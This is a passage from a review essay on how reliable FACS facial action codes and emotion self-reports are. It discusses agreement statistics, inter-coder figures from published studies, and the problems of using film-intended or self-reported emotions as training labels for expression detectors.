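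Kilem Gwet's AC1 has the same overall form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. Feng and Zhao (2016), in *Do Not Force Agreement*, explain its chance estimate as the probability that two guesses match, which is one half, multiplied by an estimate of how often coders guess. The estimated guessing rate is highest when the labels are evenly split and falls as the split becomes more uneven. For AU 24 it is about 12 per cent of frames, so chance agreement is only 0.058 and AC1 is 0.97. For the LongEmo scene reviews, on the same yes-or-no assumption, AC1 would be about 0.82, compared with an alpha of 0.13.

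Klaus Krippendorff defended alpha by arguing that coders cannot demonstrate reliability on data with too little variation. Feng and Zhao replied that coders can agree often and still get a low alpha even when the data vary enough by Krippendorff's own criterion. They also found that alpha's estimate of chance agreement falls as the coding task gets harder, although people presumably guess more on hard tasks.

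Vach and Gerke, in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, point out that AC1 and kappa compare observed agreement with conceptually different things and respond differently to the base rate. A researcher who switches to AC1 after a disappointing kappa is therefore measuring something different. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* adds that AC1 and kappa values are not comparable, so the usual verbal labels for kappa, such as "substantial", do not apply to AC1.

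Kappa's defenders seem to have the better case when the labels will train a detector. AC1 is higher for the rare AU 24 (0.97) than for AU 12 (0.94), although each coder confirmed only half of the other's AU 24 marks. In the example with equally skilled coders, kappa fell because a mark had become less trustworthy. The critics are right, though, that a low kappa alone does not show whether the coders were careless or the action unit was rare in the material.

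Much of the difficulty goes away if researchers publish separate agreement figures for "present" and "absent". Positive agreement is F1, and negative agreement is the same formula applied to "absent". For AU 24 they are 0.50 and 0.98, and for AU 12 both are 0.97. Vanbelle and colleagues show that raw agreement is an average of the two, weighted by how often the coders use each label. Coders mark AU 24 "absent" far more often than "present", so its raw agreement is much closer to 0.98 than to 0.50.

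### Different figures from the same codes

The AU 24 example gives a frame-by-frame F1 of 0.50. Counting events and accepting any overlap as a match gives perfect agreement, because each coder recorded one lip press and the two overlap. The onsets are 15 frames, or 0.6 seconds, apart, so agreement is zero if they must fall within half a second of each other and perfect if the tolerance is one second. Dividing the video into one-second windows also gives an F1 and a kappa of 1, since both coders recorded AU 24 in the fifth and sixth seconds.

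Published studies use such windows. In *Spontaneous Facial Mimicry Is Enhanced by the Goal of Inferring Emotional States*, scorers made one decision about each unit in each 1.9-second window. That was reasonable because the researchers wanted to know whether people copied an expression and did not need the exact frame. A developer who trains on single frames needs labels that are accurate to the frame, and agreement over windows will overstate how reliable those labels are.

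Counting frames can also overstate the amount of evidence. Olderbak, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2013), in *Psychometric challenges and proposed solutions when scoring facial emotion expression codes*, note that five seconds of video gives 125 frames, each closely resembling the one before. The 30 disputed AU 24 frames reflect a single disagreement about when a movement began and ended.

Averages over units also depend on the method. The plain average of F1 for AU 24 and AU 12 is 0.74, but pooling the frames for both units first gives 0.94, because AU 12 supplies most of the marks. Hinduja, Nourivandi and colleagues (2024), in *Time to retire F1-binary score for action unit detection*, recommend a pooled score, F1-micro, because class imbalance makes the usual F1 unreliable. However, a system can fail on a rare unit and its pooled score will barely drop. A plain average can also hide a bad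 unit. In *Naturalistic Emotion Decoding From Facial Action Sets*, kappa averaged 0.66, while kappa for AU 20, the lip stretcher, was between 0.21 and 0.40.

Researchers also decide which units to include in the average. *Mapping spontaneous facial expression in people with Parkinson's disease* reports an average kappa of .74 for the 11 units that both coders had found. The team left out AU 5 because only one coder had marked it, in 3 of 600 frames. Including it, with a kappa of 0, would have lowered the average to about .68. The coders did not reach acceptable reliability on AU 14, so they settled their differences by discussion and used the agreed codes in the average. Both choices are defensible and the article reports them, but both raise the average.

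With more than two coders, researchers usually average agreement over pairs. Vanbelle and colleagues give the example of five obstetricians who classified 20 fetal heart traces as normal or abnormal. Cohen's kappa, extended to five raters, was 0.45, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.67. Kappa rose to 0.75 without one obstetrician, who called traces abnormal nearly twice as often as the others. *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* describes the FACS manual's procedure, which is to calculate each coder's agreement with the others on each video. This makes it easy to spot a coder who differs from the rest.

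Comparing totals per person is the most lenient way to measure agreement. Both coders found 30 frames of AU 24 in the applicant's video, so their totals match, and would still match if they had marked entirely different frames. Totals are enough for a study of who presses their lips together most. In one comparison of software with human coders, described in a later section, the two agreed better on totals than on single frames.

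### Consistency and accuracy

For intensity scores and other ratings on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation in the ratings that comes from the things rated. One common form is:

ICC = variance between clips / (variance between clips + variance between raters + remaining error)

The earlier pair of viewers rated three smiles as 2, 4, 5 and 4, 6, 7. The variance between the smiles is 2.33, the variance between the raters is 2, and there is no remaining error, so the ICC is 0.54. A second version of the ICC, which measures consistency, leaves the variance between raters out of the denominator and gives 1. An ordinary (Pearson) correlation also gives 1, so *Automated Face Analysis for Affective Computing* recommends the ICC when differences in the raters' average level matter.

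Some FACS studies report consistency between coders where a reader would expect agreement. *Expressive Suppression Within Task-Oriented Dyads* gives an average "inter-observer agreement" of *r* = .79, which is a correlation. The mimicry study reported Cronbach's alpha, which also measures consistency and is a different statistic from Krippendorff's alpha. If one coder regularly scores smiles a step stronger than the other, neither correlation nor Cronbach's alpha may reflect the difference.

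The ICC also depends on how varied the clips are. If the raters' error variance is 0.5 and the smiles range from faint to broad with a variance of 4.5, the ICC is 0.90. If the same raters see only faint smiles with a variance of 0.5, the ICC falls to 0.50, even though their error variance is unchanged. This is the same base-rate effect seen with yes-or-no labels, applied to a scale.

None of these figures measures accuracy, which requires comparison with a more reliable standard than another coder's scores. Two coders who both learned the older rule for AU 6 might score it in every broad smile, with a kappa of 1, and both be wrong by the 2002 manual. F1 can obscure this because developers describe it in terms of precision and recall against a "ground truth", which is usually one coder's record. F1 is the same whichever of the two records is treated as the truth.

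## How reliable trained FACS coders are

Researchers used FACS for more than twenty years with little evidence of how well coders agreed on individual action units. The certification test did not provide that evidence, because its pass mark of .70 applies to all the units in a clip together, so a coder can pass while regularly missing a particular unit.

Sayette, Cohn and colleagues (2001), in *A psychometric evaluation of the Facial Action Coding System*, assessed reliability for each action unit separately. They used video from three laboratory studies designed to draw out a wide range of spontaneous expressions, in which participants smelled odours, faced social stress or encountered cues related to nicotine craving. Two certified coders scored the recordings independently, and the researchers compared their scores for whether a unit appeared, its intensity and its timing. Overall, reliability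 was good to excellent on all three, and also for the combinations of units that researchers read as emotions.

Psychologists conventionally call a kappa of about .60 good and one of about .75 excellent, but coders can reach either value and still disagree about many of the frames they mark. If two coders each mark an action unit in 10 per cent of frames, a kappa of .60 means that each leaves unmarked 36 per cent of the frames the other marks. At .75, the figure is 22 per cent.

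The later paper *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* took a less favourable view of the timing result. It cited Sayette and colleagues as evidence that agreement on timing is very hard to achieve, and did not calculate it. Both readings could be fair, since the result depends on how large a timing difference researchers accept as agreement. The paper also scored intensity on three levels instead of five, which Sayette and colleagues had suggested as a way to raise reliability. Their suggestion implies that coders cannot consistently make the distinctions the five-level scale requires.

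The coders in the 2001 study also worked from the 1978 manual, so its figures may not hold for the cheek raiser (AU 6) under the stricter 2002 rule.

### Passengers, actors and infants

People filmed in ordinary life talk, move about and produce faint or partial expressions. *Naturalistic Emotion Decoding From Facial Action Sets* used hidden-camera video of passengers reporting lost luggage at an airport. One certified coder scored 39 clips, most of them 20 to 28 seconds long, and another certified coder scored a random 12 per cent of them. Their frame-by-frame kappa averaged 0.66, with a standard deviation of 0.18. The researchers judged agreement satisfactory for every action unit except AU 20, the lip stretcher, whose kappa was between 0.21 and 0.40. With that much spread, some of the units they accepted probably had kappas nearer 0.5 than 0.7.

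Photographs of actors gave similar results. Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021), in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, had three certified coders score 604 pictures from two books in which professional actors respond to written scenarios. The researchers had already excluded 127 pictures because a hand covered the face or the head tilted too far. They measured agreement with the same formula as the Ekman-Friesen index. The median was 0.71, about what two coders get if each records seven units and five are the same. A quarter of the pictures checked for agreement scored 0.54 or lower, and a quarter scored 0.80 or higher.

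Le Mau and colleagues called these values lower than ideal and attributed them to the use of still pictures, which show no movement. The coders also had no video of the actor's face at rest for comparison. Median agreement varied with the emotion in the scenario, from 0.53 for sadness and 0.57 for fear to 0.77 for surprise and 0.84 for contempt, although the contempt figure is based on only ten pictures.

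*Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* used recordings of 20 professional actors enacting 13 emotions and tested fifteen certified coders before assigning the main work. Each group of three coded the same eight recordings of one actor, and each coder's score was their average agreement with the other two on which action units were present. Three coders scored below 0.60 and were excluded, and another left for private reasons. The remaining 11 scored from 0.65 to 0.87, with an average of 0.75.

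This is unusually good evidence of what a researcher can expect from a certified coder, because most articles describe one or two coders whom the team already trusted. All fifteen had passed the same test, yet one in five fell well short of its pass mark on new material. Eight recordings are a small sample, though, and a good coder grouped with a poor one would also get a low average. The 0.75 probably somewhat overestimates later performance, because the researchers calculated it from the same recordings they used to choose the coders, and some of the 11 will have done well partly by luck.

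The highest agreement figures come from a much simpler task. Salvadori, Messinger and colleagues (2026), in *Smiling in time*, filmed 58 infants face to face with their mothers, their fathers and a stranger at four and eight months of age. Six trained coders classified each second of video as positive, negative or neutral, and counted a smile whenever the lip corner puller (AU 12) acted, with or without the cheek raiser. Before coding alone, they had to reach a kappa of at least 0.70 with a senior coder. That coder later checked about 15 per cent of the infant data, and kappa was 0.83 at four months and 0.89 at eight. People can therefore agree closely, second by second, on one conspicuous movement, but full FACS coding requires them to score every unit in every frame.

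### Easy and difficult units

Smiles are among the easiest movements to code. AU 12 moves a large area of skin in a direction that few other units share, and people smile often enough to give coders plenty of examples. In the study of children playing a guessing game, Mui and colleagues found an intraclass correlation of .86 for the intensity of AU 12 and .83 for AU 6, the cheek raiser, which was scored under the stricter 2002 rule. Although AU 6 is difficult to separate from AU 12, two coders can therefore agree on it when they apply the same edition and score only two units.

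Several units around the mouth do worse. The lip stretcher (AU 20) pulls the corners of the mouth sideways, as ordinary speech does. In 28 of the lost-luggage clips, the main coder marked AU 20 for only about 13 seconds, compared with about two minutes for the inner brow raiser (AU 1). Those 13 seconds were spread over ten clips, and the passenger was speaking in nine of those clips. At a kappa of 0.30, coders who mark a unit in 2 per cent of frames confirm only about a third of each other's marks.

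*Mapping spontaneous facial expression in people with Parkinson's disease* coded eight people describing an activity they had enjoyed and found unacceptable agreement on only one unit, AU 14, the dimpler. This unit tightens the corners of the mouth, and the sign can be a small crease on one side. The study left out jaw and open-mouth movements because speech made them too difficult to code.

Le Mau and colleagues quote published figures showing that agreement varies widely between action units. In the Extended Cohn-Kanade database (CK+), a collection of short videos of people making expressions on instruction, the mean kappa was 0.75 frame by frame and 0.82 at the apex, with single units ranging from 0.04 to 0.92. Agreement is better at the apex because the movement is strongest there and coders do not have to decide when it began. For RU-FACS, where nobody told people how to move their faces,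 Le Mau and colleagues give a mean of 0.70 and a range for single units of 0.00 to 0.64.

The RU-FACS mean is higher than every value in the reported range, so the two figures must describe different sets of codes or different calculations. Le Mau and colleagues took them from separate publications. Depending on which figure they saw, readers would conclude that the labels were fairly good or that at least one unit had no agreement beyond chance.

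### How much the second coder checks

Published agreement figures usually cover only the part of the video that two people coded. One person codes the rest, and researchers assume those codes are about as reliable.

| Source | Material | Part coded twice | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skiendziel and colleagues | stills of posed expressions | 50 of 640 stills | index of .83 |
| Schneider and colleagues | medical students in consultations | 30 seconds from each of a fifth of the videos | 90.5 per cent on the index |
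| *Naturalistic Emotion Decoding From Facial Action Sets* | passengers with lost luggage | 12 per cent of videos | mean kappa 0.66 |
| Salvadori and colleagues | infants' smiles | about 15 per cent | kappa 0.83 and 0.89 |
| Mui and colleagues | children's smiles | 25 per cent of clips | ICC .83 and .86 |
| *Mapping spontaneous facial expression in people with Parkinson's disease* | people telling a story | two of eight people | mean kappa .74 |
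| Le Mau and colleagues | photographs of actors | 211 of 604 photographs | median match 0.71 |
| *Expressive Suppression Within Task-Oriented Dyads* | pairs working on a task | 60 of 88 recordings | mean *r* = .79 |

Double-coding a tenth of the material can be enough for a common action unit, but such a sample contains very little of a rare one. Twelve per cent of the 39 lost-luggage clips is about five clips. At the rate the main coder marked AU 20, five clips would contain a little over two seconds of it, so the poor reliability figure for AU 20 is uncertain, as a good one would be.

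The main coder in the Parkinson's study found 18 units across the eight people, but the second coder saw only two of those people, and the researchers could calculate kappa for only 11 units. The other seven have no agreement figure, although the article analyses them in the same way. Six of the 18 units appeared in only one person each, so checking any two people would have missed some of them.

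Researchers also leave whole kinds of measurement out of their reliability checks. In the study of actors' videos, they calculated agreement only on which units were present, explaining that their analyses did not use timing or intensity. Yet they also reported analysing how long each unit lasted from onset to offset, which depends on timing that nobody had checked. Salvadori and colleagues did not have a second coder check the coding of the adults' smiles, though half of their question concerned how adults and infants respond to each other. They compared the coding with the output of a program, PyAFAR, on 42 videos and found an F1 of 0.74, but this comparison does not show whether the coder or the program was wrong when they disagreed.

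*Expressive Suppression Within Task-Oriented Dyads* had a second coder for about two-thirds of its recordings, far more than the other studies did. However, it reports only a correlation, which is less informative than the statistics in some of those studies.

### Consensus, drift and shared habits

The average kappa of .74 in the Parkinson's study includes AU 14, on which the two coders agreed only after discussion. The discussion probably improved the codes, because two people looked at every disputed movement. But the resulting agreement is not evidence of reliability, since coders who discuss each case until they agree will always agree.

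If the AU 14 codes settled by discussion counted as a kappa of 1, the other ten units must have averaged about .71. If AU 14 had instead kept an original kappa of, say, .30, the average for all 11 units would have been about .68. A later author who quotes only the .74 therefore reports a figure that partly measures agreement reached through discussion.

Consensus can also hide a disagreement that would reappear with other coders. If one coder tends to see a dimple whenever the mouth corner tightens and the other requires a clear crease, the pair may adopt the view of the more senior or persuasive coder. Another pair could adopt the opposite view, and both laboratories would publish good agreement.

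Coders' standards can shift without any discussion. Girard and Cohn (2016) list this measurement drift among the main difficulties of observational research. A coder who spends months on faint smiles may gradually accept fainter evidence than the manual requires. Two coders who compare notes can drift away from the manual together, so the agreement between them stays high. According to *Artifact, bias, and complexity of assessment*, Behaviorist Book Club's summary of a 1977 review by the psychologist Alan Kazdin, drift and coders' expectations can both make agreement misleadingly high, and the remedies are blind coding, simple definitions and repeated training. FACS can hardly offer simple definitions, given the length of its manual, but researchers can use the other two remedies.

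Blind coding is fairly common. The coder in the Parkinson's study, for example, worked without sound and without knowing how severely each person's condition affected the face. Checks for drift are less common. A team could have its coders score some early clips again at the end, without telling them which ones, or score a set of recordings that experts have already coded. The certification test makes a similar comparison with expert coding, but only once, when a coder qualifies.

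Training inside one team creates a similar problem from the start. Salvadori and colleagues' coders learned to match a senior coder, who then checked their work. If the senior coder counted very slight lip movements as smiles, the trainees would have learned to do so too, and kappa would have been just as high. This may not matter much for comparing infants at four and eight months, since the threshold would be consistent, but it would matter to someone who pooled the data with another team's.

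No study in the table had two laboratories code the same video independently, so one cannot tell from the figures how far one team's codes can replace another's. Sayette and colleagues filmed people in different situations but used one pair of coders. The fifteen coders recruited for the actors' videos come closest to a test across teams, and their scores varied more than a reader of a typical article would expect. Reviews have not filled this gap either. Clark and colleagues reviewed 55 studies of people's responses to products and tabulated the coding method, purpose, products and checks on emotion, but not the agreement between coders.

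### Movement is easier to agree on than emotion

People who name emotions often agree less than FACS coders do, particularly when they see only a short clip. In *When human coders and machines disagree on the meaning of facial affect*, participants, their peers and trained judges agreed well on labels such as confusion, boredom and delight after watching a full 30-minute video of a person. When coders applied the same labels to eight-second clips, without that context or familiarity with the person, agreement fell below chance. A FACS coder needs much less context, mainly the person's neutral face and the surrounding frames.

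The lost-luggage recordings show the same contrast. Before any FACS coding, the researchers asked administrative staff at a technical university to mark when each passenger's mental state changed. Two said the task was extremely difficult, partly because nobody could say when a state was changing. A third thought the passengers were just talking and felt nothing in particular. The researchers then turned to four people with relevant experience, including a FACS coder, and kept only the stretches of the clips on which these four agreed. But the certified coders could score movement throughout the clips and mostly agreed on it.

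The comparison favours FACS partly because its coders had long training, while the office staff had only guidelines. The coders also scored only the clips that survived the judges' selection. Even so, someone who disputes a FACS code can point to a furrow or a bulge in a particular frame and look it up in the manual, but there is no similar way to check whether a passenger felt resigned or annoyed.

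### Totals over a whole recording

Many studies analyse totals rather than the single frames on which coders disagree. The lost-luggage study used the total seconds each unit was active in a clip, the Parkinson's study added up intensity over 600 frames, and Schneider and colleagues multiplied intensity by duration. Small differences in timing can cancel out in such totals, so the frame-by-frame kappa understates the reliability of the numbers these studies analyse.

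The Spearman-Brown formula, a standard result in the theory of psychological tests, predicts how much adding more material helps:

reliability of the total = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *r* is the reliability of a score from one clip and *k* is the number of similar clips whose scores are added together. If two coders' smile totals for single clips correlate at .50, their totals over four clips should correlate at .80, and over ten clips at about .91. A researcher who wants to know which patients smile most can therefore get a dependable answer from fairly unreliable codes, given enough video of each patient.

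The formula assumes that the errors in one clip are unrelated to the errors in the next. A coder who scores the cheek raiser (AU 6) in every broad smile, even when it is absent, repeats the same error, so it adds up across clips instead of averaging out. People who smile broadly also get more false AU 6 scores than people who smile faintly, so the totals exaggerate the difference between them.

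## What self-report can and cannot validate

FACS codes describe only movement, so researchers who want to know what a person felt usually ask. Reisenzein, Studtmann and Horstmann (2013), in *Coherence between emotion and facial expression*, give two reasons why self-report is the traditional check on whether an experiment produced the intended emotion. People know their own feelings as nobody else can, and they can describe them more specifically than any instrument could record. A job applicant can say, "I was nervous about the salary question but pleased with my answer," which is more detail than a recording of the face or heart would supply.

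Treating this answer as the correct label assumes that the applicant is aware of the emotion, describes it truthfully, means by "nervous" what other people mean by it, and is talking about the seconds that the camera recorded.

### Awareness and the effect of asking

People cannot report an emotion they have not noticed. How often emotions go unnoticed depends partly on what an emotion is, and Mauss, Zerwas and colleagues (2024), in *Coherence of emotional response systems*, sort theories of emotion into two groups. On the latent view, which includes basic emotion theory, a central mechanism such as fear causes the feeling, the behaviour and the bodily changes, so a frightened person might have a pounding heart without realising they are afraid. On the emergent view, no such mechanism exists, and people perceive an emotion when several responses happen to resemble one. Unnoticed fear makes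 little sense on that view, so lack of awareness is much less of a problem for self-report.

Asking people about their feelings can also change their reaction. In *The Effects of Measuring Emotion*, Kassam and Mendes (2013) had people count backwards in sevens or thirteens. To make some of them angry, an evaluator who sounded annoyed and incompetent criticized them. To make others ashamed, an evaluator gave the same criticism in a warm tone. A control group heard no criticism. Before and after the task, half the participants answered 24 questions about their feelings, and the other half answered 24 questions about their use of technology.

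During a second, neutral task, cardiac output (the volume of blood the heart pumps per minute) rose about five times as much in angered participants who had not reported their feelings as in those who had. Reporting made no significant difference to cardiac output in the shame and control groups. Two coders also rated from silent video how angry or ashamed the participants looked, and reporting had no significant effect on those ratings. This last result is mildly reassuring for anyone who works with faces, but with only 15 to 19 people in each group, the researchers could easily have missed a small effect.

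Simpler ways of asking people about their feelings seem to affect them less. Mauss and colleagues compared people who turned a dial to rate their feelings during a film with people who only watched, and found little or no difference in their behaviour or physiology. Using a dial takes one judgement, whereas the 24 questions included statements such as "I am losing my temper", which might well make an angry person stop and think.

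### Truthfulness and social pressure

An applicant who felt bored has good reason to deny it to the recruiter. Laboratory participants have less at stake, but their answers may still follow social norms or their guesses about the study's purpose, as Winkler and Appel (2024) warn in *Measuring dynamic emotional experiences in response to media stimuli*.

*Automatic Recognition of Facial Displays of Unfelt Emotions* (2017) describes a database of genuine and faked expressions, for which people watched videos chosen to cause an emotion. The researchers asked them whether they had felt it. Most said yes, but the researchers did not record the answers, so users of the database cannot remove the people who said no. Participants who have just watched a disgusting film can also guess which answer the researchers hope for.

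*The Indian Spontaneous Expression Database for Emotion Recognition* (2015) presented its study to participants as a survey about video clips, so that they would not know their emotions were being assessed. But the question they answered was ambiguous, because it asked them to note the emotions that each clip communicated and how intensely they felt them. Someone unmoved by a sad scene might reasonably have written "sadness" because the clip communicated it. *Advancing Face-to-Face Emotion Communication* (2025) avoids this confusion. Its 73 participants watched actors express emotions and rated separately what the video expressed and what they themselves felt.

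### Words and scales

People differ in how finely they distinguish emotions, which psychologists call emotional granularity. One person may describe three different states as "angry", "hurt" and "disappointed", while another calls them all "upset". In *Multicomponent approach reveals differences in affective responses among children and adolescents*, participants rated their emotions after watching clips chosen to cause joy, amusement and other states. Children and adolescents often reported joy and amusement together, whichever of the two the clip was meant to cause, while adults separated them more. The ratings alone are not enough to tell whether the younger viewers felt both emotions or used the two words for one feeling.

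A questionnaire can merge emotions that people can tell apart. BP4D, the predecessor of the BP4D+ database described earlier, offered participants "happiness/amusement" and "nervous/fear" as single options. An applicant who was slightly nervous and one who was terrified would choose the same option and differ only in the intensity they reported. Combining happiness with amusement is awkward for research on smiles, because Reisenzein and colleagues found that smiling is much more closely linked to amusement than to other positive emotions.

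People also use rating scales differently. If two applicants are equally happy but one habitually gives middling scores, their ratings will differ by a point or two. This matters less when researchers compare ratings from the same person, since the habit affects them all. In the studies that Reisenzein and colleagues reviewed, amusement and smiling typically correlated at about .3 to .6 across people, and at about .6 to .7 within one person over different jokes or moments. Differences in scale use probably explain part of that gap. Reisenzein and colleagues attribute some of it to the films in the across-person studies, which contained several funny moments, so an overall rating did not correspond to any single smile.

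### Matching a report to the frames

A three-minute film has 4,500 frames at 25 frames per second. Suppose a viewer is amused for 20 seconds, feels little for the rest, and truthfully reports amusement at the end. If a developer copies that label to every frame, 500 frames will have the right label and 4,000 the wrong one.

In *A High-Resolution Spontaneous 3D Dynamic Facial Expression Database*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues describe how they collected self-reports and action unit codes for BP4D. Forty-one students did eight tasks of one to four minutes each, including hearing a joke, holding a hand in ice water and being insulted by the experimenter. After each task they rated 11 feelings from "very slightly" to "extremely". FACS coders then scored the segment of about 20 seconds in which the face was most active. The rating covers the whole task, while the action units cover only a small part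 of it. If a student grimaced at the first insult and then stayed angry with a still face, the grimace would be paired with a rating based mostly on the later anger.

A rating made afterwards also depends on memory. Daniel Kahneman's research on remembered experience found that people judge an episode largely by its most intense moment and its end. Suppose one viewer's distress in the three minutes of a film is 2, 2 and 8 out of 10, and another's is 8, 2 and 2. Their average distress is the same, but if memory gives equal weight to the peak and the end, the first will remember an 8 and the second a 5. Some researchers ask for the peak instead. In *Tearjerkers may leave some eyes dry*, a study of viewers from adolescence to old age, participants rated the peak intensity of nine states after each film. Such a rating is easier to interpret, but it doesn't show when the peak came.

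Researchers can match self-reports more closely to individual video frames by having people rate their feelings continuously with a dial or slider. This gives a value for every moment and relies little on memory. Viewers can manage one scale easily and two with some practice, so someone who wants ratings of eight emotions has to show the film several times or use different groups of viewers. Ratings also lag behind feelings. If a viewer turns the dial two seconds late, the rating for a two-second smile will arrive just after the smile has ended. Mauss and colleagues similarly recommend comparing two records at several delays because some responses, such as blood pressure, are slower than the face.

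Applicants cannot rate their feelings on a dial during an interview. In such situations, researchers record the event and have the person rate their feelings while watching the recording afterwards. The recording helps the person remember, and Winkler and Appel cite a study in which viewers' ratings when they saw a film again correlated strongly with their original ratings. But applicants who watch themselves smile may conclude that they were happy. Their ratings would then partly describe the face and could not serve as an independent check on it. Replaying only the questions would avoid this, but would probably prompt their memory less well.

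The best-known use of prompted reports is a 1994 experiment by Rosenberg and Ekman. They showed people short films that could provoke disgust and fear. In a procedure called cued review, participants rated how strongly they had felt each of several emotions at many points in the film. Rosenberg and Ekman compared these ratings with the participants' facial expressions at the same points. Reports and expressions matched well in both timing and kind of emotion, and matched better at more intense moments. This was the first evidence of a moment-to-moment link between the two, which one rating per film could not have shown.

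Reisenzein and colleagues describe the same result less favourably. Across all emotions, participants showed a matching expression at about half of the moments for which they reported an emotion. Rosenberg and Ekman gave no separate figure for disgust, but Reisenzein and colleagues think it was almost certainly lower. Both descriptions can be right, because an expression can accompany an emotion far more often than chance and still be missing half the time. The figure estimates p(expression | emotion), whereas inferring an emotion from an expression requires p(emotion | expression).

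### Using the film as the label

Collecting self-reports for many moments is slow, so many researchers label each recording with the emotion the stimulus was meant to cause. Everyone who watches a sad film gets the label "sad". This takes almost no effort and leaves no gaps in the data, but it assumes that everyone reacts the same way.

Researchers have known for decades that the same film can cause different emotions in different viewers. Ancoli (1979), in *Psychophysiological Response Patterns of Emotion*, found this for the films in the study, and observed that earlier work on bodily responses had assumed one film would cause the same emotion in everyone.

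Guo, Francoeur and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Differentiation in Speech Emotion Recognition*, measured how often individual viewers felt the emotion a clip was meant to evoke. Ninety-seven students each watched six film clips, one for each of six basic emotions, and rated how strongly they had felt all six. They felt the intended emotion at least a little 97 per cent of the time, but they also felt other emotions 89 per cent of the time, and the intended emotion was the strongest only 79 per cent of the time. Labelling each recording by its clip would therefore name the wrong main emotion in about one case in five. One of the clips for surprise shows a woman on a bicycle being hit by a truck, and some viewers may have felt more horror or sadness than surprise.

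The team also calculated a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.15 between the intended emotion and the student's report, treating them as labels from two coders. This figure understates the agreement because the intended label was always a single emotion and could not fully match the many reports that included several.

In *ViE-Take*, a dataset on how emotions affect drivers who have to take over from an automated car, participants watched material chosen to put them in one of four states, such as pleasant and excited or unpleasant and calm. Their own ratings matched the intended state 57 to 75 per cent of the time, depending on the state. The researchers considered the material effective because every figure was above 50 per cent. That is a fair test of whether the material influenced people, but as labels for individual drivers, the intended states would be wrong 25 to 43 per cent of the time. Timing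 may explain some of the mismatch, because the drivers gave their ratings after the car had asked them to take over, which can itself be alarming.

Researchers usually publish average ratings, which can show that clips caused the intended emotions in a group overall, but not what any one viewer felt. Supervised learning needs a label for each viewer, so these averages are not enough to validate its labels. In *Emognition dataset*, the average rating of each emotion was higher after the clip meant to cause it than after any other clip, although some clips caused several emotions.

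Guo, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *MAD*, collected three kinds of label for the same recordings. Fifty outside annotators labelled 16 film clips by content, the 18 participants reported their own emotions after each clip, and ten observers judged the participants' faces. When the team trained a model on some participants and tested it on others, they used only the content labels, because differences in how people assess themselves might confuse the comparison. All 18 viewers of a clip then get the same label, which makes the task tidier but removes some real differences in feeling. A model that scores well may also have learned to recognise which film someone was watching.

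The same dataset shows that such a label can change when the viewers' feelings do not. MAD sorts its clips into seven emotions, or into four for a simpler task. In the four-emotion version, two clips labelled "angry" become "fearful", and a documentary clip labelled "disgusted" becomes "sad".

### Correcting for unreliable measures

Random errors in reports and in facial coding make the connection between the two look weaker than it is. Test theory has a formula for this effect, called attenuation:

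observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

Suppose a researcher finds a correlation of 0.30 between how much people smiled in an interview and how happy they said they were. The smile scores have a reliability of 0.7 and the reports 0.6. Even if smiling and happiness were perfectly correlated, these two measures would correlate at only about 0.65, the square root of 0.7 × 0.6. The estimated true correlation is therefore 0.30 / 0.65, or 0.46. A low observed correlation is weaker evidence against a link between faces and feelings than it first appears.

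The correction is only as accurate as the reliability estimates it uses, and the reliability of an emotion report is hard to establish. Asking the applicant again an hour later measures a different state or a memory of the first answer. If the reliability of the reports were 0.4 instead of 0.6, the corrected correlation would be 0.57. Correcting also widens the confidence interval. With 50 applicants, an observed correlation of 0.30 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.53, and dividing by 0.65 widens it to 0.04 to 0.82.

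The formula also assumes that the errors in the two measures are random and unrelated. Applicants who want to seem cheerful will both smile more and claim to be happier, so the observed correlation will be too high, and the correction will push it higher still. The correction does not help when a rating covers three minutes and the facial codes cover 20 seconds, because both measures can be perfectly repeatable and still describe different stretches of time. It also can't show what a viewer felt when the label is the emotion a film was meant to evoke. It adjusts only one number that summarises a group, so the individual reports keep all their errors, and a model trained on them will learn from the same faulty labels.

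### What a report does establish, and why the body cannot replace it

If the applicant says after the interview, "I was anxious", the researcher knows that the applicant chose that description in answer to that question at that time. The answer is good evidence of some anxiety, unless the applicant had a reason to invent it. It can also overturn a label from another source, such as a panel's "happy" or the emotion the interviewer's questions were meant to cause. When the same person rates several situations, the ratings can show fairly well which felt worse. Observers' labels do not supply this information reliably. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) found that speech models trained on observers' labels predicted speakers' own ratings of pleasantness moderately and their ratings of arousal not at all.

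Guo, Qiao and their co-authors recommend physiological signals partly because they are harder to manipulate than self-reports. But these signals may still be poor evidence of which emotion is present. Skin conductance, which rises when people sweat slightly, reflects arousal and cannot separate fear from excitement. Winkler and Appel add that it also responds to novelty, deep breathing and the effort of a task, and that about 10 per cent of people show no variation in it.

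Combining many bodily signals has not solved the problem. *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018) pooled 202 laboratory studies of the autonomic nervous system, which controls heart rate, sweating and other automatic functions. Emotions changed the body, with average increases in 59 per cent of the measurements. But the pattern of changes did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another, and responses varied considerably within each emotion. Defenders of distinct bodily patterns reply that laboratory methods are often too weak to reveal them. Siegel and colleagues found that the method of causing the emotion, such as a film or an imagined scene, explained little of the variation.

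Kassam and Mendes separated anger from shame by bodily responses, without relying on what participants said. Earlier research had linked anger to a larger rise in cardiac output and less resistance in the blood vessels. But researchers can link a bodily pattern to anger only by studying people they already believe to be angry, either because those people said so or because an experimenter provoked them. Any error in the reports or the provocation therefore carries over to the bodily measure. If the applicant's skin conductance jumps at the salary question, the researcher still has to determine whether the cause was anxiety, excitement or the effort of mental arithmetic.

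## How often the predicted expression accompanies a reported emotion

To test the expressions that basic emotion theory predicts, such as 6+12 for happiness, researchers provoke an emotion, perhaps with a film clip or a foul smell, record the face, and compare its movements with what the person reports feeling. The results are therefore subject to all the weaknesses of self-report.

### What would make an expression diagnostic

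In their 2019 review, Barrett and colleagues set four criteria that a facial configuration must meet before anyone can infer an emotion from it.

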